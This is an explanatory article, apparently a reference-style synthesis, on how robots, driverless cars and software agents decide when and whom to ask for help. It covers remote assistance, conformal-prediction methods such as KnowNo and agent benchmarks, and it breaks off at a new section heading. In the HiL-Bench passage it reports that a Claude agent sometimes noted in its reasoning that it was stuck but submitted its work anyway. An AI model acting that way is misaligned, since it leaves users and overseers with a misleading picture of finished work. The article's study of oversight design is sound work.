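# How autonomous systems should ask for help: whom to contact, what to send and through which interface

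## What a help request is and which design questions it raises

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions to reach a goal without step-by-step instruction, such as a delivery robot, driverless taxi, drone or software agent. All such systems meet situations their developers did not prepare them for. One way to cope is to ask for help by sending a message to a person or another machine and using the reply to continue. Robots have asked their operators questions since around 2000, and driverless taxis now send such questions from city streets.

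*Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Limonad and colleagues, 2020), a paper on preparing autonomous systems for events that nobody predicted, describes a case that illustrates most of the difficulties. A delivery vehicle is crossing a factory yard when it finds its narrow route blocked by a large unknown object, which may be only an empty cardboard box or a windblown plastic bag. The vehicle can learn a good deal on its own by photographing the object, comparing the picture with images on the internet, and gently prodding the object with an arm or its own body. It then has to push the object aside, go round it or call for help. This investigation may require sensors and arms that routine deliveries never use, or access to the yard's security cameras and to other robots, so the designers have to provide for it in advance.

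The vehicle in front of the box has reached a decision point, where a system must choose between acting, stopping and asking. Fong, Thorpe and Baur described a very similar situation two decades ago in *Robot as Partner*. A mobile robot's range sensors give conflicting readings about whether its path is blocked. If the robot waits, the path may never clear. A detour may use too many resources, and driving on may wreck the robot. But an operator who looks at the camera image may see that driving on is acceptable.

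A help request is a message that a system initiates to ask for information, permission or physical action. The helper is the person or machine that receives it. Many machines that need help never send such a message. Zilberstein (2015), in *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*, classifies machines by whether their planning accounts for the people who could help them. Zilberstein gives two examples of systems whose planning leaves out human intervention. An ordinary robot vacuum cleaner has no representation of a person carrying it upstairs. The Mars rover Curiosity enters a safe mode when it detects certain irregularities, reports its status and waits for engineers to construct a new plan. A vacuum cleaner that texts its owner "please move me to floor 2" is different, because its plan includes a human action and the uncertainty about whether and when it will happen. The text message is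 a help request in the full sense. The rover's report is a borderline case because the rover starts the exchange, but the engineers have to work out what it needs.

### Five questions, and why routine prompts may not answer them

Marron and colleagues list what a designer has to settle before a system can ask for help in unexpected circumstances:

1. Should the system contact a human or another machine?
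2. Should the helper sit in a remote control centre or be physically close to the system?
3. What skills and capabilities must the helper have?
4. What information should the system send?
5. What interfaces does the system need for such help to work?

They leave all five open. Their position paper bases its design principles on discussions with scientists and professionals and on a workshop for students, so the list is a good checklist and no more. Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019) had warned in *Autonomics*, the earlier paper that introduced the factory-yard vehicle, that the human a system calls on may be inattentive, confused or undecided. A designer therefore also has to decide what the system does when no usable answer comes, which the list omits.

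Marron and colleagues acknowledge that software has always prompted people at important moments, but they say that asking in unexpected circumstances needs special attention and "perhaps different design". They don't give reasons at that point, but the rest of the paper does. A printer's developer can foresee that it will run out of paper, write the message in advance and assume that the reader will be able to fetch more. Marron and colleagues call an object unexpected if the system has no representation of that kind of thing, or cannot connect the object with its representation at run time. In either case, a vehicle that meets such an object, like the box in the yard, cannot name what it is asking about. It has to send evidence, such as a picture, the object's size and how it moved when prodded, and let the helper identify it. Recording that evidence can also go wrong. Software that stores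 objects only as members of known classes may misclassify an object that fits none of them, or drop it. If the software stores properties instead, it can record "large, light, in the way" without assigning the object to a class.

The paper's reasons why autonomous systems will always meet surprises also matter for who helps them. Successful systems end up in places their developers don't know, so the developers can't predict who will be nearby. To save time and money, developers also leave out unlikely events and rely on "natural help from nearby humans", which makes the design depend on bystanders whose role nobody has specified. Attackers look for situations the developers did not prepare for, and could stage an obstacle or pose as a helper.

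Some help requests resemble routine prompts, though. The robot in *Robot, asker of questions* (Fong, Thorpe and Baur, 2003) had a ready-made question, "Can I drive through?", to which it always attached an image from its forward camera. Its developers had foreseen the decision but not the particular obstacle. A yard vehicle could probably make many of its requests this way, choosing from a fixed set of questions and attaching open-ended evidence. Asking is harder when the vehicle cannot tell which decision it faces, because then no question in the set fits.

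### Information, permission and physical action

A vehicle that asks "Is this box empty?" is requesting information. The answer changes the vehicle's model of the yard, but the vehicle still chooses what to do. Robotaxis ask such questions in traffic. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport accident investigator, describes how a Waymo car in Austin asked a remote agent whether it had stopped for a school bus with active signals, and the agent answered no while the bus's red lights were flashing.

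A request such as "May I cross the solid line?" asks for permission. The vehicle may perceive its surroundings accurately and lack only the authority to act. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind the standard levels of driving automation, gives an example in an SAE International interview, *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). A double-parked vehicle blocks the lane, and an automated vehicle can pass it only by crossing a double yellow line into the oncoming lane. The automated vehicle reports the problem to a person in the fleet's operations centre.

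"Please move the box" asks for physical action, which advice cannot replace. One of the messages that Fong and colleagues gave their robot also asked for physical help: "Stopped due to rollover danger. Can you come over and help?"

Existing classifications tend to cover only two of these. Zilberstein gives three reasons for involving a person: people may be better at observing or inferring the situation, they may be able to do things the machine cannot, such as climbing stairs, and they may do the same thing with a different level of competence, such as removing a stuck light bulb without breaking it. The first is a reason to ask for information and the other two are reasons to ask for action, but none concerns permission. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020), a study of drone teams for firefighters and other emergency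 services, does include permission. In its model, a person can intervene by providing information, changing what a drone has permission to do, or issuing a command. The model leaves out physical help, although in the study's river-rescue scenario people in a boat reach the victim whom the drone has found.

A single blocked route can call for all three kinds of help in turn. Suppose the yard vehicle sends a picture of the box in its way and asks whether the box is empty. If the helper can see that it is, the vehicle pushes it aside. If the box is full of machine parts, the vehicle has to go round it, and because the only gap lies across the solid line that marks off a footpath, it needs permission to cross. If people are using the footpath, or the gap is too narrow, someone has to come and move the box. A system that could only ask whether the box is empty would remain stuck in the last two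 cases, even if the answer were correct.

Designers also have to watch for questions that ask for two things at once. "Can I drive through?" may mean "is that solid?" or "do you accept the risk?", and the robot cannot tell from a bare "no" which question the helper answered. Another message from Fong's robot is worded more carefully. It reports motion, shows an image, asks whether this is an intruder and says that the robot will follow him if the answer is yes. The operator supplies a fact and knows what the robot will do with it. In the drone system of Agrawal and colleagues, the same click can give permission or only information, depending on the autonomy setting. A drone with little autonomy waits for a person to confirm a sighting before it starts tracking, so the confirmation works as permission. A drone with more autonomy starts tracking at once and asks meanwhile, so the confirmation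 is only information.

### Remote assistance, remote driving, supervision and override

The nearest term in regulation is remote assistance. SAE International, the engineering body that maintains the levels of driving automation, defines it as information or advice that a remotely located human provides to a vehicle with an automated driving system while that vehicle operates without a driver. The term covers the help rather than the request, and the help can go beyond answering a question. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which cites this definition, describes a crash in Santa Monica in which a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old, who reported minor injuries. A remote agent in Michigan contacted the emergency services and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb.

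In other respects remote assistance is the narrower idea. It applies to vehicles, and the helper is a human at a distance who gives information or advice. This excludes a worker who lifts the box out of the way and another robot that lends its camera. BSI (2023), the British standards body, narrows the term further in its vocabulary for automated vehicles by excluding the driving itself, the fallback manoeuvre and any immediate safety-critical intervention. The helper is there to get a trip going again, and a vehicle should not rely on one to prevent an imminent collision.

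BSI (2023) defines remote driving as the real-time performance of the driving task by a distant person. In Wendling's example of the blocked lane, the person in the operations centre can watch through the vehicle's cameras and steer it past the obstacle with a joystick, which is remote driving, or send instructions and let the vehicle carry out the manoeuvre, which is remote assistance. By the logic of the standard, the first vehicle is Level 3, where a person must stand ready to take over, and the second is Level 4, where the vehicle must be able to bring itself to a safe stop. Both vehicles sent the same help request about the same obstacle and are classed differently only because of the form of the response. An industry consortium, AVSC (2023), makes the same distinction in its best practice, where the remote person offers guidance, suggestions or recommendations and has no direct control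 of the vehicle.

Continuous supervision differs from a help request in who has to notice the trouble. Engineers speak of a human in the loop when people make all the key decisions, and of a human on the loop when the machines decide for themselves while people set the goals and supervise. Agrawal and colleagues want a human on the loop for their drones. Such a supervisor may step in at any time, but only after seeing that something is wrong. With help requests, the machine has to detect the trouble, so people no longer need to watch every vehicle in the yard. The drawback is that a machine will not ask for help if it fails to detect its own difficulty.

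Override also starts with the human, and it replaces a decision the machine has made or is about to make. In one of the drone scenarios, a drone with a low battery starts looking for another drone to keep tracking a victim. The operator stops the search and assigns the job to a drone of their choice. The first drone had asked the other drones for a replacement, but not the operator.

A system may also need help without having detected the need. Marron and colleagues treat this as a separate design problem, which they call passive acceptance of help. A passer-by should be able to warn a vehicle of danger ahead, and a control centre should be able to force it to stop. A vehicle stuck without a connection should at least display its identity and perhaps its state, on a printed sticker if necessary, so that people who find it can act or tell its owner. Harel and colleagues give a small example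 from a factory, where a worker has dropped a contact lens that the delivery vehicle cannot see and has to stop the vehicle at once. The vehicle's own help requests would be useless to that worker, however well designed. A system therefore needs a way to request help and a way to receive help it hasn't requested. A forced stop from the control centre is both an override and a form of passive help.

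### What engineers already practise

For decades, people usually ran robots from a distance by direct control, in which an operator works hand controllers while watching video. Supervisory control reduced this work by having the human divide a problem into a sequence of tasks for the robot to perform, then monitor the robot and occasionally take over part of the control. Fong and colleagues noted that a supervised robot that runs into difficulty can only carry on badly or stop. They proposed collaborative control as an alternative, which *Collaborative Control* (Fong, Thorpe and Baur, 1999) presents as a model in which the robot makes requests of the human and treats the human as an "imprecise, limited source of information", much like any other noisy part of the system.

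The version they built exchanged about thirty kinds of message. Each of the robot's questions had attributes such as its priority, its expiry time, and the expertise and accuracy a good answer required. The software used these to choose which question to ask the operator, who could attend to only one at a time. If it got no reply, the robot could change its behaviour, for instance by acting more autonomously.

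In the 2003 study, Fong and colleagues watched eight volunteers each drive such a robot around a cluttered laboratory for about an hour, using a handheld computer. The researchers provoked questions from the robot by feeding in false sensor readings and secretly stalling the motors. When the robot reported a high temperature and asked for a new safety limit, two volunteers set the limit as high as they could, one of them so that the robot would not bother her again, while a third raised it only a little. Another volunteer, faced with questions about temperature, a narrow passage and speed in quick succession, began to ignore the robot and did so until it refused to move. The researchers concluded that human assistance is a limited resource, and that a robot which asks too often will lose it. With only eight volunteers and a set of interviews, the study cannot establish how often operators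 in a working yard would ignore a robot that asks too much, but it does show that this happens and that sensible people can answer the same question quite differently.

Agrawal and colleagues drew up seventeen "probing questions" to help engineers define requirements, the written statements of what a system must do. Engineers are meant to put the questions to firefighters and other users before anyone builds the drones. Three of them apply directly to help requests. The first asks what triggers a person's feedback or command, which may be a request from the drone, some event, or the person's own sense of the situation. The second asks what the feedback should contain, and the third asks how the drone should respond to it, for example by updating its picture of the scene or by acting on what that picture contains. Marron and colleagues do not cover the trigger or the response. The drone questions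 mostly assume that the helper is already known, since a mission has a commander, and none of them deals with a request that goes unanswered. The method has also not had a hard test. Agrawal's team applied it to a second scenario, a burning building, but answered the questions themselves from notes of earlier meetings with firefighters and went no further than models on paper.

Few requirements yet cover how a robot should ask for help. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) collects 361 requirements from 14 standards, technical reports and research papers. Eleven concern a human's power to override the robot or shut it down, while only three concern a decision aid that must notify its operator when it cannot handle a problem. Three is a slight undercount, because requests also appear under other headings. For example, one requirement on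 safe modes requires a robot that has exceeded its safety threshold to take protective action or request that the operator take control, but it does not specify what the robot should send with the request.

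## Whether to ask, and whether to ask a human or a machine

A system at a decision point can act alone, ask a person or ask another machine. Designers can compare these options with one formula for the expected loss, the average cost of taking an option many times over in similar cases:

expected loss = chance of error × cost of an error + cost of asking

Asking for help takes the helper's time, delays the system, and may lead a helper who gets too many questions to stop answering. A system that acts alone avoids these problems.

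### One calculation for both choices

The numbers in this example are invented. The delivery vehicle in front of the box in the factory yard has a 90% chance of making the right decision on its own. A human helper would be right 98% of the time and costs 3 units per question, while a machine helper would be right 96% of the time and costs 0.5 units. A wrong decision costs 100 units, perhaps because the vehicle crushes a crate of machine parts.

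| Option | Chance of error | Cost of asking | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act alone | 10% | 0 | 10 |
| Ask a human | 2% | 3 | 5 |
| Ask a machine | 4% | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The vehicle should ask the machine, but the margin is small and the choice depends on how much an error costs. The human prevents two more errors per hundred decisions than the machine but costs 2.5 units more per question, so asking the human is better once an error costs more than 2.5 / 0.02 = 125 units. If an error costs less than about 8 units, the vehicle should act alone, because even the machine's advice costs more than it saves.

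The helper's accuracy should be measured on the cases where the vehicle is uncertain, not averaged over all decisions, because the vehicle asks only about those cases. If the machine is right in only 93% of them, its expected loss rises to 7.5. The human's expected loss is 5, so the human is the better choice even though the loss from an error is still 100. The loss from an error at which the two helpers are equally good falls from 125 to 50.

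A shared blind spot has this effect. Black plastic sheeting that confuses the vehicle's sensors will probably also confuse a helper with similar sensors or training. In the extreme case, the helper is an exact copy of the vehicle's software and receives the same picture. It makes the same mistakes, so asking leaves the chance of error at 10% and adds the penalty for asking, for a total loss of 10.5. The vehicle would do better not to ask. A blurred picture can mislead a person too, so designers should check that the human's 98% holds on the puzzling cases.

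The formula simplifies by treating every error as equally bad, although a needless detour does less harm than a crushed crate, and by representing all waiting with a single number. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the autonomous agents research community, points to older models that weigh the burden of an interruption against the value of what the helper might say, and to transfer-of-control strategies that also account for delays.

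Scoring a robot on its questions means deciding, at least implicitly, how much each one should count against it. *PACT* (2026), a study of robots that assist a person through a series of steps, divides accuracy by one plus the number of questions per step. A robot that gets 90% of its steps right without asking scores 0.90. If it asks one question in every ten steps, it needs 99% accuracy to reach the same score. Under this formula, an extra question improves the score only if it raises the expected number of correct steps by more than the current score. At 0.90, the robot should ask only where it is almost certain to be wrong otherwise. That may suit a robot that hands someone kitchen tools, since handing over the wrong one is little worse than asking. In the yard, an error costs 33 times as much as a question to a human, and a vehicle tuned to this score would crush many boxes because it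 asked too rarely.

### How a system can tell that it is unsure

To use the formula, a system must estimate its own chance of error. Most learned systems attach a score between 0 and 1 to each answer they could give. A designer can read that score as the chance of being right only if the system is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers it scores at 0.9 are right, and likewise for other scores. Language models often give high scores to plausible but false answers. If the yard vehicle scores its plan at 0.99 when such plans succeed only 90% of the time, it will estimate its expected loss at 1 instead of 10 and won't ask anyone.

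Conformal prediction is a statistical method that does not take the scores at face value. It compares them with the scores the same system produced on past cases, and it returns a set of answers that contains the right one at a rate the designer chooses. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it to decide when a robot should send a help request. They called their method KnowNo, for "know when you don't know". In one of their examples, a person tells a kitchen robot to place the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The method works as follows:

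1. A language model reads a text description of the scene and the instruction, and writes four possible next steps, A to D. The program adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the program records the probability of each letter. Comparing whole sentences would be misleading, because a longer sentence tends to get a lower probability just for being longer.
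3. Before the robot goes to work, the researchers collect example scenarios, 400 in these experiments, and mark the right option in each. For every scenario they compute one minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. A high value means that the model gave the right option little weight.
4. They sort the 400 values. For a success rate of 85% they take the value in position 341, because 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, which they round up. Suppose that value is 0.7. In at least 341 of the 400 scenarios, then, the right option had a probability of 0.3 or more, and 0.3 becomes the threshold.
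5. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.3. If exactly one survives, the robot carries it out. If several survive, it shows them to a person and asks which is right.

Suppose the model gives the plastic bowl 0.48 and the metal bowl 0.41. The plastic bowl is the right choice, but both options clear the threshold, so the robot asks. If the person had said "the plastic bowl", the scores might be 0.93 and 0.03, and the robot would go ahead. In practice, Ren and colleagues set the threshold slightly more strictly than in step 4, so that the target holds with 99% confidence for the particular 400 scenarios they drew.

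If the new scenario comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its value is equally likely to land in any of the 401 positions in the ranking, so the chance that it lands in one of the lowest 341 is just over 85%. This justification for the threshold doesn't require the model's scores to be accurate. A poor model gives low probabilities to right options, which lowers the threshold, so more options pass and the robot asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues tried an older model, GPT-3.5, it favoured the letters D and E over A and B. It still reached the target for choosing plans, but it would have asked for help in 86% of kitchen scenarios, compared with 67% for the model they mainly used.

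This argument does not hold for tasks with several steps, because each action changes what the robot sees next. Ren and colleagues therefore treat the whole sequence of steps as one case and score it by its worst step.

"Robots That Ask For Help" compares KnowNo with a simpler rule, which adds options to a set, highest score first, until their scores sum to a chosen level. The simulated tests used coloured blocks and bowls on a table, with 200 trials each for vague descriptions, vague numbers ("a few blocks") and vague positions. KnowNo's success rate stayed closest to the 85% target. A real robot arm then sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, some of which the robot did not know. With a target of 75%, KnowNo chose the right plan in 76% of trials and asked for help in 58% of steps. The simpler rule needed help in 72% of steps to reach the same success rate, and without any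 help the robot chose correctly in 41% of trials.

The saving is modest, as KnowNo still asked for help at least once in 92% of the food-sorting trials. In the office kitchen, the robot chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks, because the guarantee covers the choice of plan but not the arm's ability to carry it out.

Unlike the expected-loss calculation, this guarantee does not account for how serious each error is. The 85% is an average over scenarios, so a metal bowl in the microwave counts the same as a block on the wrong side of a bowl. A designer who wants to account for the difference must choose a separate target for each kind of decision. The guarantee also holds only if new scenarios resemble the calibration examples, and an object that is unexpected in the sense of Marron and colleagues is unlikely to be among 400 examples from the yard. Option E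 may still receive enough probability to trigger a question, but this is no longer guaranteed.

### What later work corrected

In three years of further work on robots, researchers have questioned KnowNo's assumptions but have not overturned its mathematics. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) criticises KnowNo for assuming that the helper is always right and for ignoring whether a question is easy to answer. Ren and colleagues had themselves listed faithful help as a condition of their guarantee. If the robot asks in 67% of scenarios and the helper answers 10% of those questions wrongly, the failure rate can rise from 15% to almost 22%. Because KnowNo assumes that whoever answers is correct, a designer can use it to decide when the robot should ask, but not whom it should ask.

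*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops another assumption, that the robot can do whatever it decides to do. Its robot arm samples ten possible movements from its control software and predicts the outcome of each with a learned simulator. A model that handles images and text describes these outcomes in words and scores how well each matches the instruction. It also scores a "none of the above" option. Conformal prediction again narrows the options to a set. If only one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks the user to clarify. If only "none of the above" remains, a clearer instruction wouldn't help, so the robot asks a person to take over the arm and later learns from the correction. KnowNo doesn't distinguish between requests for information and requests for physical action.

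Yuan and colleagues also found one cause of over-asking. When a model is overconfident in ambiguous cases, calibration compensates by keeping more options, so the robot asks even when the instruction is clear. Prompting the model to reason step by step did not fix this and often pushed the rate of questions close to 100%. They instead had the model first list what the user might mean and how likely each meaning is, then score the movements under each meaning. When a user asks for a block to be put in the hole on their "dominant-hand side", the model then allows for the user being left-handed instead of settling on the right-hand hole.

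In Yuan and colleagues' tests on a real arm, clarification questions raised the success rate on ambiguous instructions 15 percentage points above that of an earlier method that did not calibrate its scores, a difference of three trials out of 20 per task. The effect on workload looks firmer. In the block-insertion task, a person intervened in about 5% of the steps, compared with 26% for a method that requests help whenever several versions of the control software disagree. Yuan and colleagues counted each spoken question as a single step of intervention, which understates the burden if the user has to stop other work to answer.

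The requirement that new cases resemble old ones has proved harder to remove. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) credits KnowNo with using a statistical rule for seeking help instead of an uncalibrated cut-off. It cautions that this requirement, called exchangeability, is less plausible when a system takes many steps in a row. Scoring a whole sequence by its worst step helps only if the new sequence resembles the old ones. No threshold helps a robot that fails to notice its own difficulty, as *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) points out.

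### Learning when the helper will do better

An unsure system has no reason to ask if the helper would do no better. One machine-learning approach to this problem, called learning to defer, trains a model to either make a decision itself or hand it to a helper. The training data contain the right answer to each case, as for an ordinary classifier, and also the helper's answer. The model has an extra output that means "pass this on", or one for each helper if there are several. Training penalises the model for its own errors when it answers, and for the helper's errors plus the act of asking when it defers. The model thus learns both how to answer and which kinds of case the helper handles better.

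A helper's overall accuracy can be misleading, as an invented record of 1,000 past decisions shows. The yard vehicle handles 900 of the cases well and is uncertain about the other 100. Across all 1,000 cases, machine helper X makes 40 errors (96% accuracy) and helper Y makes 60 (94%). But X makes 7 of its errors in the 100 uncertain cases, while Y makes only 3 there. Deferring those cases to X gives an expected loss of 7.5 per decision, compared with 3.5 for Y and 5 for the human. X's greater accuracy on the other 900 cases does not help the vehicle, because it never asks about them.

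The method depends on that record. Someone has to collect the helper's answers to many cases, including cases the system would not normally pass on, and this is expensive when the helper is a person. The record also goes out of date when a new shift starts in the control centre or a supplier updates the helper's software. There is no record for an object that nobody has encountered before.

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) studies a robot that explores partly unknown ground while a remote operator supervises. The operator can suggest waypoints, but badly timed advice adds to the operator's workload without improving the robot's progress. The paper models the choice of when to ask as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard way to plan when some of what matters cannot be observed and has to be estimated. At each moment, the robot estimates how well it is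 moving, what its surroundings are like, how skilled the operator is, and whether help is likely to improve its progress, then either continues or asks. It can also take trends into account, so if its progress has stalled but is recovering, it may do better to wait than to ask. KnowNo, by contrast, asks whenever more than one option remains, regardless of who would answer. The 2026 paper considers only one human operator, so it does not compare asking a human with asking a machine.

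### Whether software agents ask too seldom or too often

Software agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks with tools such as a code editor or a database, now provide the best measurements of this behaviour. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 tasks in programming and database queries and removed or obscured three to five pieces of essential information in each. One database task is to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". Another is about schools in northern California but names schools in southern California. The agents had a tool for asking a human, with a language model standing in for the human. It released the missing information only if a question was aimed at one of the gaps, and otherwise called the question irrelevant.

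The table shows the share of tasks each agent solved in at least one of three attempts, first with all the information and then with the option to ask for what was missing. "Gaps resolved" is the share of missing items that the agent asked about successfully, and "questions on target" is the share of its questions that were relevant.

| Agent and task | Solved, full information | Solved, had to ask | Gaps resolved | Questions on target |
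|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, programming | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4, programming | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, programming | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
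| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The two GPT models asked too little. Gemini on database tasks and Claude on programming tasks left many gaps open and also wasted most of their questions, so the same agent can ask both too little and too much. Detecting a gap and acting on it were also separate skills. In 45% of one class of Claude's failures, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

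Most of the gaps became apparent only during the work. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude the task description and the asking tool but no access to the database, the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. An agent that asks all its questions at the start will therefore miss many important ones.

These results exaggerate how badly agents do in ordinary work, because the researchers kept only tasks that agents almost never solved without asking, and a single unresolved gap was enough to fail a task. Training can reduce this weakness. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model with a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant one, plus a bonus for the share of gaps it found. Leaving the bonus aside, a question is worth asking under this scheme if it has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. The trained model asked better questions and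 solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa.

Newer models gain a great deal from asking when instructed to. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks built from real freelance software jobs that each paid at least $4,000. The agent first questions a simulated client, then has to build the software without further guidance. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks without a client, 49% after questioning one, and 75% when it received the full requirements at the start. GLM-5.3 Flash went from 5% to 39% and then 71%. The strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 67% after questioning the client. Since the instructions required agents to clarify critical details, these figures measure the value of asking, not the agents' readiness to ask. Depending on the model, agents later misstated between 2.8% and 6.4% of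 the requirements that the client had fully disclosed. The chance of error after asking in the expected-loss formula has to include such misunderstandings, which a count of the helper's correct answers would miss.

An agent may ask too few questions or too many, depending on how it decides when to ask. According to *CONTRA* (2026), methods that leave the decision to the model often miss necessary questions. ClarifyGPT instead generates several programs from the same requirements and asks about points where the programs behave differently. This catches hidden ambiguity but produces many unnecessary questions. *CONTRA* adds a step to filter these out. On a benchmark of programming problems, it balanced missed and unnecessary questions better than the methods it was compared with, across four coding agents.

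*Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of underspecified programming tasks, found that as agents ask more questions, the burden on the user grows but performance often levels off or declines. *ClarEval* (2026) tested eleven coding agents and found that they struggled with ambiguous terms and often questioned users inefficiently.

All these studies use simulated users, who never tire of answering questions. There is less data from real use. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes Anthropic's analysis of millions of interactions, which found that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, stops to ask questions during complex tasks more often than people interrupt it. This is evidence that such agents do not simply proceed without asking. But the analysis counted questions without checking whether they were needed or how many necessary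 questions the agent failed to ask, and Anthropic was studying its own product.

The same report found that, on Anthropic's service for developers, some form of human oversight covers 87% of the actions agents take in simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% in complex ones, such as writing a compiler. The expected-loss calculation implies that people should check complex work more if errors in it do more harm. They may check it less because a complex task contains so many actions that approving each one takes too much time, which is a reason to look for helpers that require less human time.

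### Machine helpers and correlated errors

The most detailed design for choosing between human and machine helpers comes from a patent application for Cruise, a developer of driverless cars. Rust, Vogt and colleagues (2017), in *System and Method for Remotely Assisting Autonomous Vehicle Operation*, describe a router that receives a car's help request, identifies its subject and sends it to a human expert, an "AI expert" or another car. The router can also split a request between helpers, or send it to several and combine their answers by vote. It ranks waiting requests by subject, so that one about a pedestrian comes before one about a stationary object. A patent application is not evidence that anyone used the design or that it works.

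The AI expert in this design runs on many computers at once and can draw on databases and data from other vehicles. Software developers can build a similar arrangement from language models, in which a small, cheap model does the routine work and passes difficult cases to a larger one. The expected-loss formula favours such a helper because asking it a question adds so little to the expected loss. The AI expert can also draft answers for a human expert to choose from, which should reduce the human's effort.

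Another car can help by providing a better view, even if it is no cleverer than the car that asks. If a lorry hides part of the junction, a car can request access to the cameras of a vehicle on the far side and may then resolve the situation without contacting anyone else. The drones in the emergency-response study by Agrawal and colleagues also turn to one another when a battery runs low.

A program can also approve routine actions on a person's behalf. The simplest kind checks each action against a list, so that a coding agent may run tests without asking but not delete files. A more flexible kind uses a second language model to review what the first proposes. Yuan and colleagues warn that such reviewers tend to accept actions that are plausible but wrong.

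How much a machine helper adds depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the system that asks. Suppose the yard vehicle asks three machines, each right in 93% of puzzling cases, and follows the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 1.4% of the time. Asking three questions adds 1.5 units of loss, so the expected loss is 2.9, well below the 5 expected from asking the human. If the three machines are copies that fail together, the majority is wrong 7% of the time and the expected loss is 8.5. The votes look the same in both cases, and the vehicle learns no more from unanimous copies than from one of them.

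Machines can share an error without exchanging messages. Marron and colleagues suggest that when a self-driving car encounters one empty lane and a long queue in the other, it should join the queue, since the empty lane is probably blocked. This is sensible if the drivers ahead have seen the obstruction. But if every car in the queue follows the same rule and has only copied the one in front, a queue of twenty cars is no better evidence of a blockage than the first car alone.

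Some indirect evidence suggests that related models share weaknesses. Trinh and colleagues found that each family of models had its own pattern of failure and that the two GPT models both tended to proceed confidently on false beliefs. This suggests that an agent should seek advice outside its own family, but the finding doesn't show how often two models fail on the same case. A designer can measure that directly by giving the system and its proposed helper the same puzzling cases and counting how often both are wrong. Different evidence should help more than a second opinion on the same evidence. A camera on the other side of the box adds information even if both robots run the same software, although that software may still misclassify the box from both angles.

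### Whether a machine can give permission

One might accept all this for questions of fact and still object to a machine giving permission. If the yard vehicle crosses the line into the footpath and injures someone, a person must be accountable for the decision, because a program cannot be. On this view, a machine helper may report that the footpath is clear, but only a human may authorize the vehicle to cross the line.

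In practice, information and permission are hard to separate. The Waymo car in Austin asked a human helper only a factual question about the school bus, and drove past the bus after getting a wrong answer. If a system will act as soon as it learns a certain fact, whoever supplies the fact has in effect made the decision. A rule that lets machine helpers give information but not permission therefore provides little protection unless the system needs separate approval before it acts. The Austin case also shows that human helpers can be wrong.

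People can also give permission in advance. In an example from Mirsky and colleagues, a personal assistant program that manages someone's calendar may move a routine appointment by itself but should ask before cancelling an important meeting. They recommend that users set limits on an agent's resources, tools and scope without having to specify every action. The yard's safety manager could do the same by allowing vehicles to cross the footpath line at walking pace if nobody is within ten metres. A program that checks the distance and releases the vehicle only applies permission the manager has already given. The manager is then accountable for the rule, and the operator is accountable for the program that applies it.

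Users of coding agents already delegate in this way. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users increasingly approve the agent's actions automatically and interrupt more often when something looks unusual. Requiring a person to approve every action also has drawbacks. Mirsky and colleagues point out that repeated requests burden users, and that passing a decision to a person achieves little if that person lacks the context, time or expertise to judge it. A tired supervisor who approves everything is formally accountable but prevents few errors.

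Permission given in advance can account only for situations its author foresaw. Suppose a burst pipe has flooded the footpath and people are walking in the vehicle's lane instead. The manager's conditions are met because nobody is near the footpath, but the manager never considered that pedestrians might be in the vehicle lane. A program that applies the rule literally would release the vehicle, and one that reinterprets it would grant permission that no person gave. Here the objection to machine permission is sound, and the vehicle should ask someone with the authority to change the rule. Rust and colleagues describe a similar limit for a car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle. If the car's own settings rule out crossing the double yellow line, a human expert may take control or draw a new lane on a screen for the car to follow.

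It must also be clear beforehand who that person is. Marron and colleagues ask who is responsible for getting an executive from an airport to a meeting if the driverless taxi fails: the taxi, the taxi company, the executive or the employer who booked the trip. They recommend settling such roles in advance. For the footpath, this means recording who wrote the rule, under which conditions a program may apply it, and whom the vehicle must ask when it is unclear whether those conditions are met.

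## A remote control centre or someone nearby

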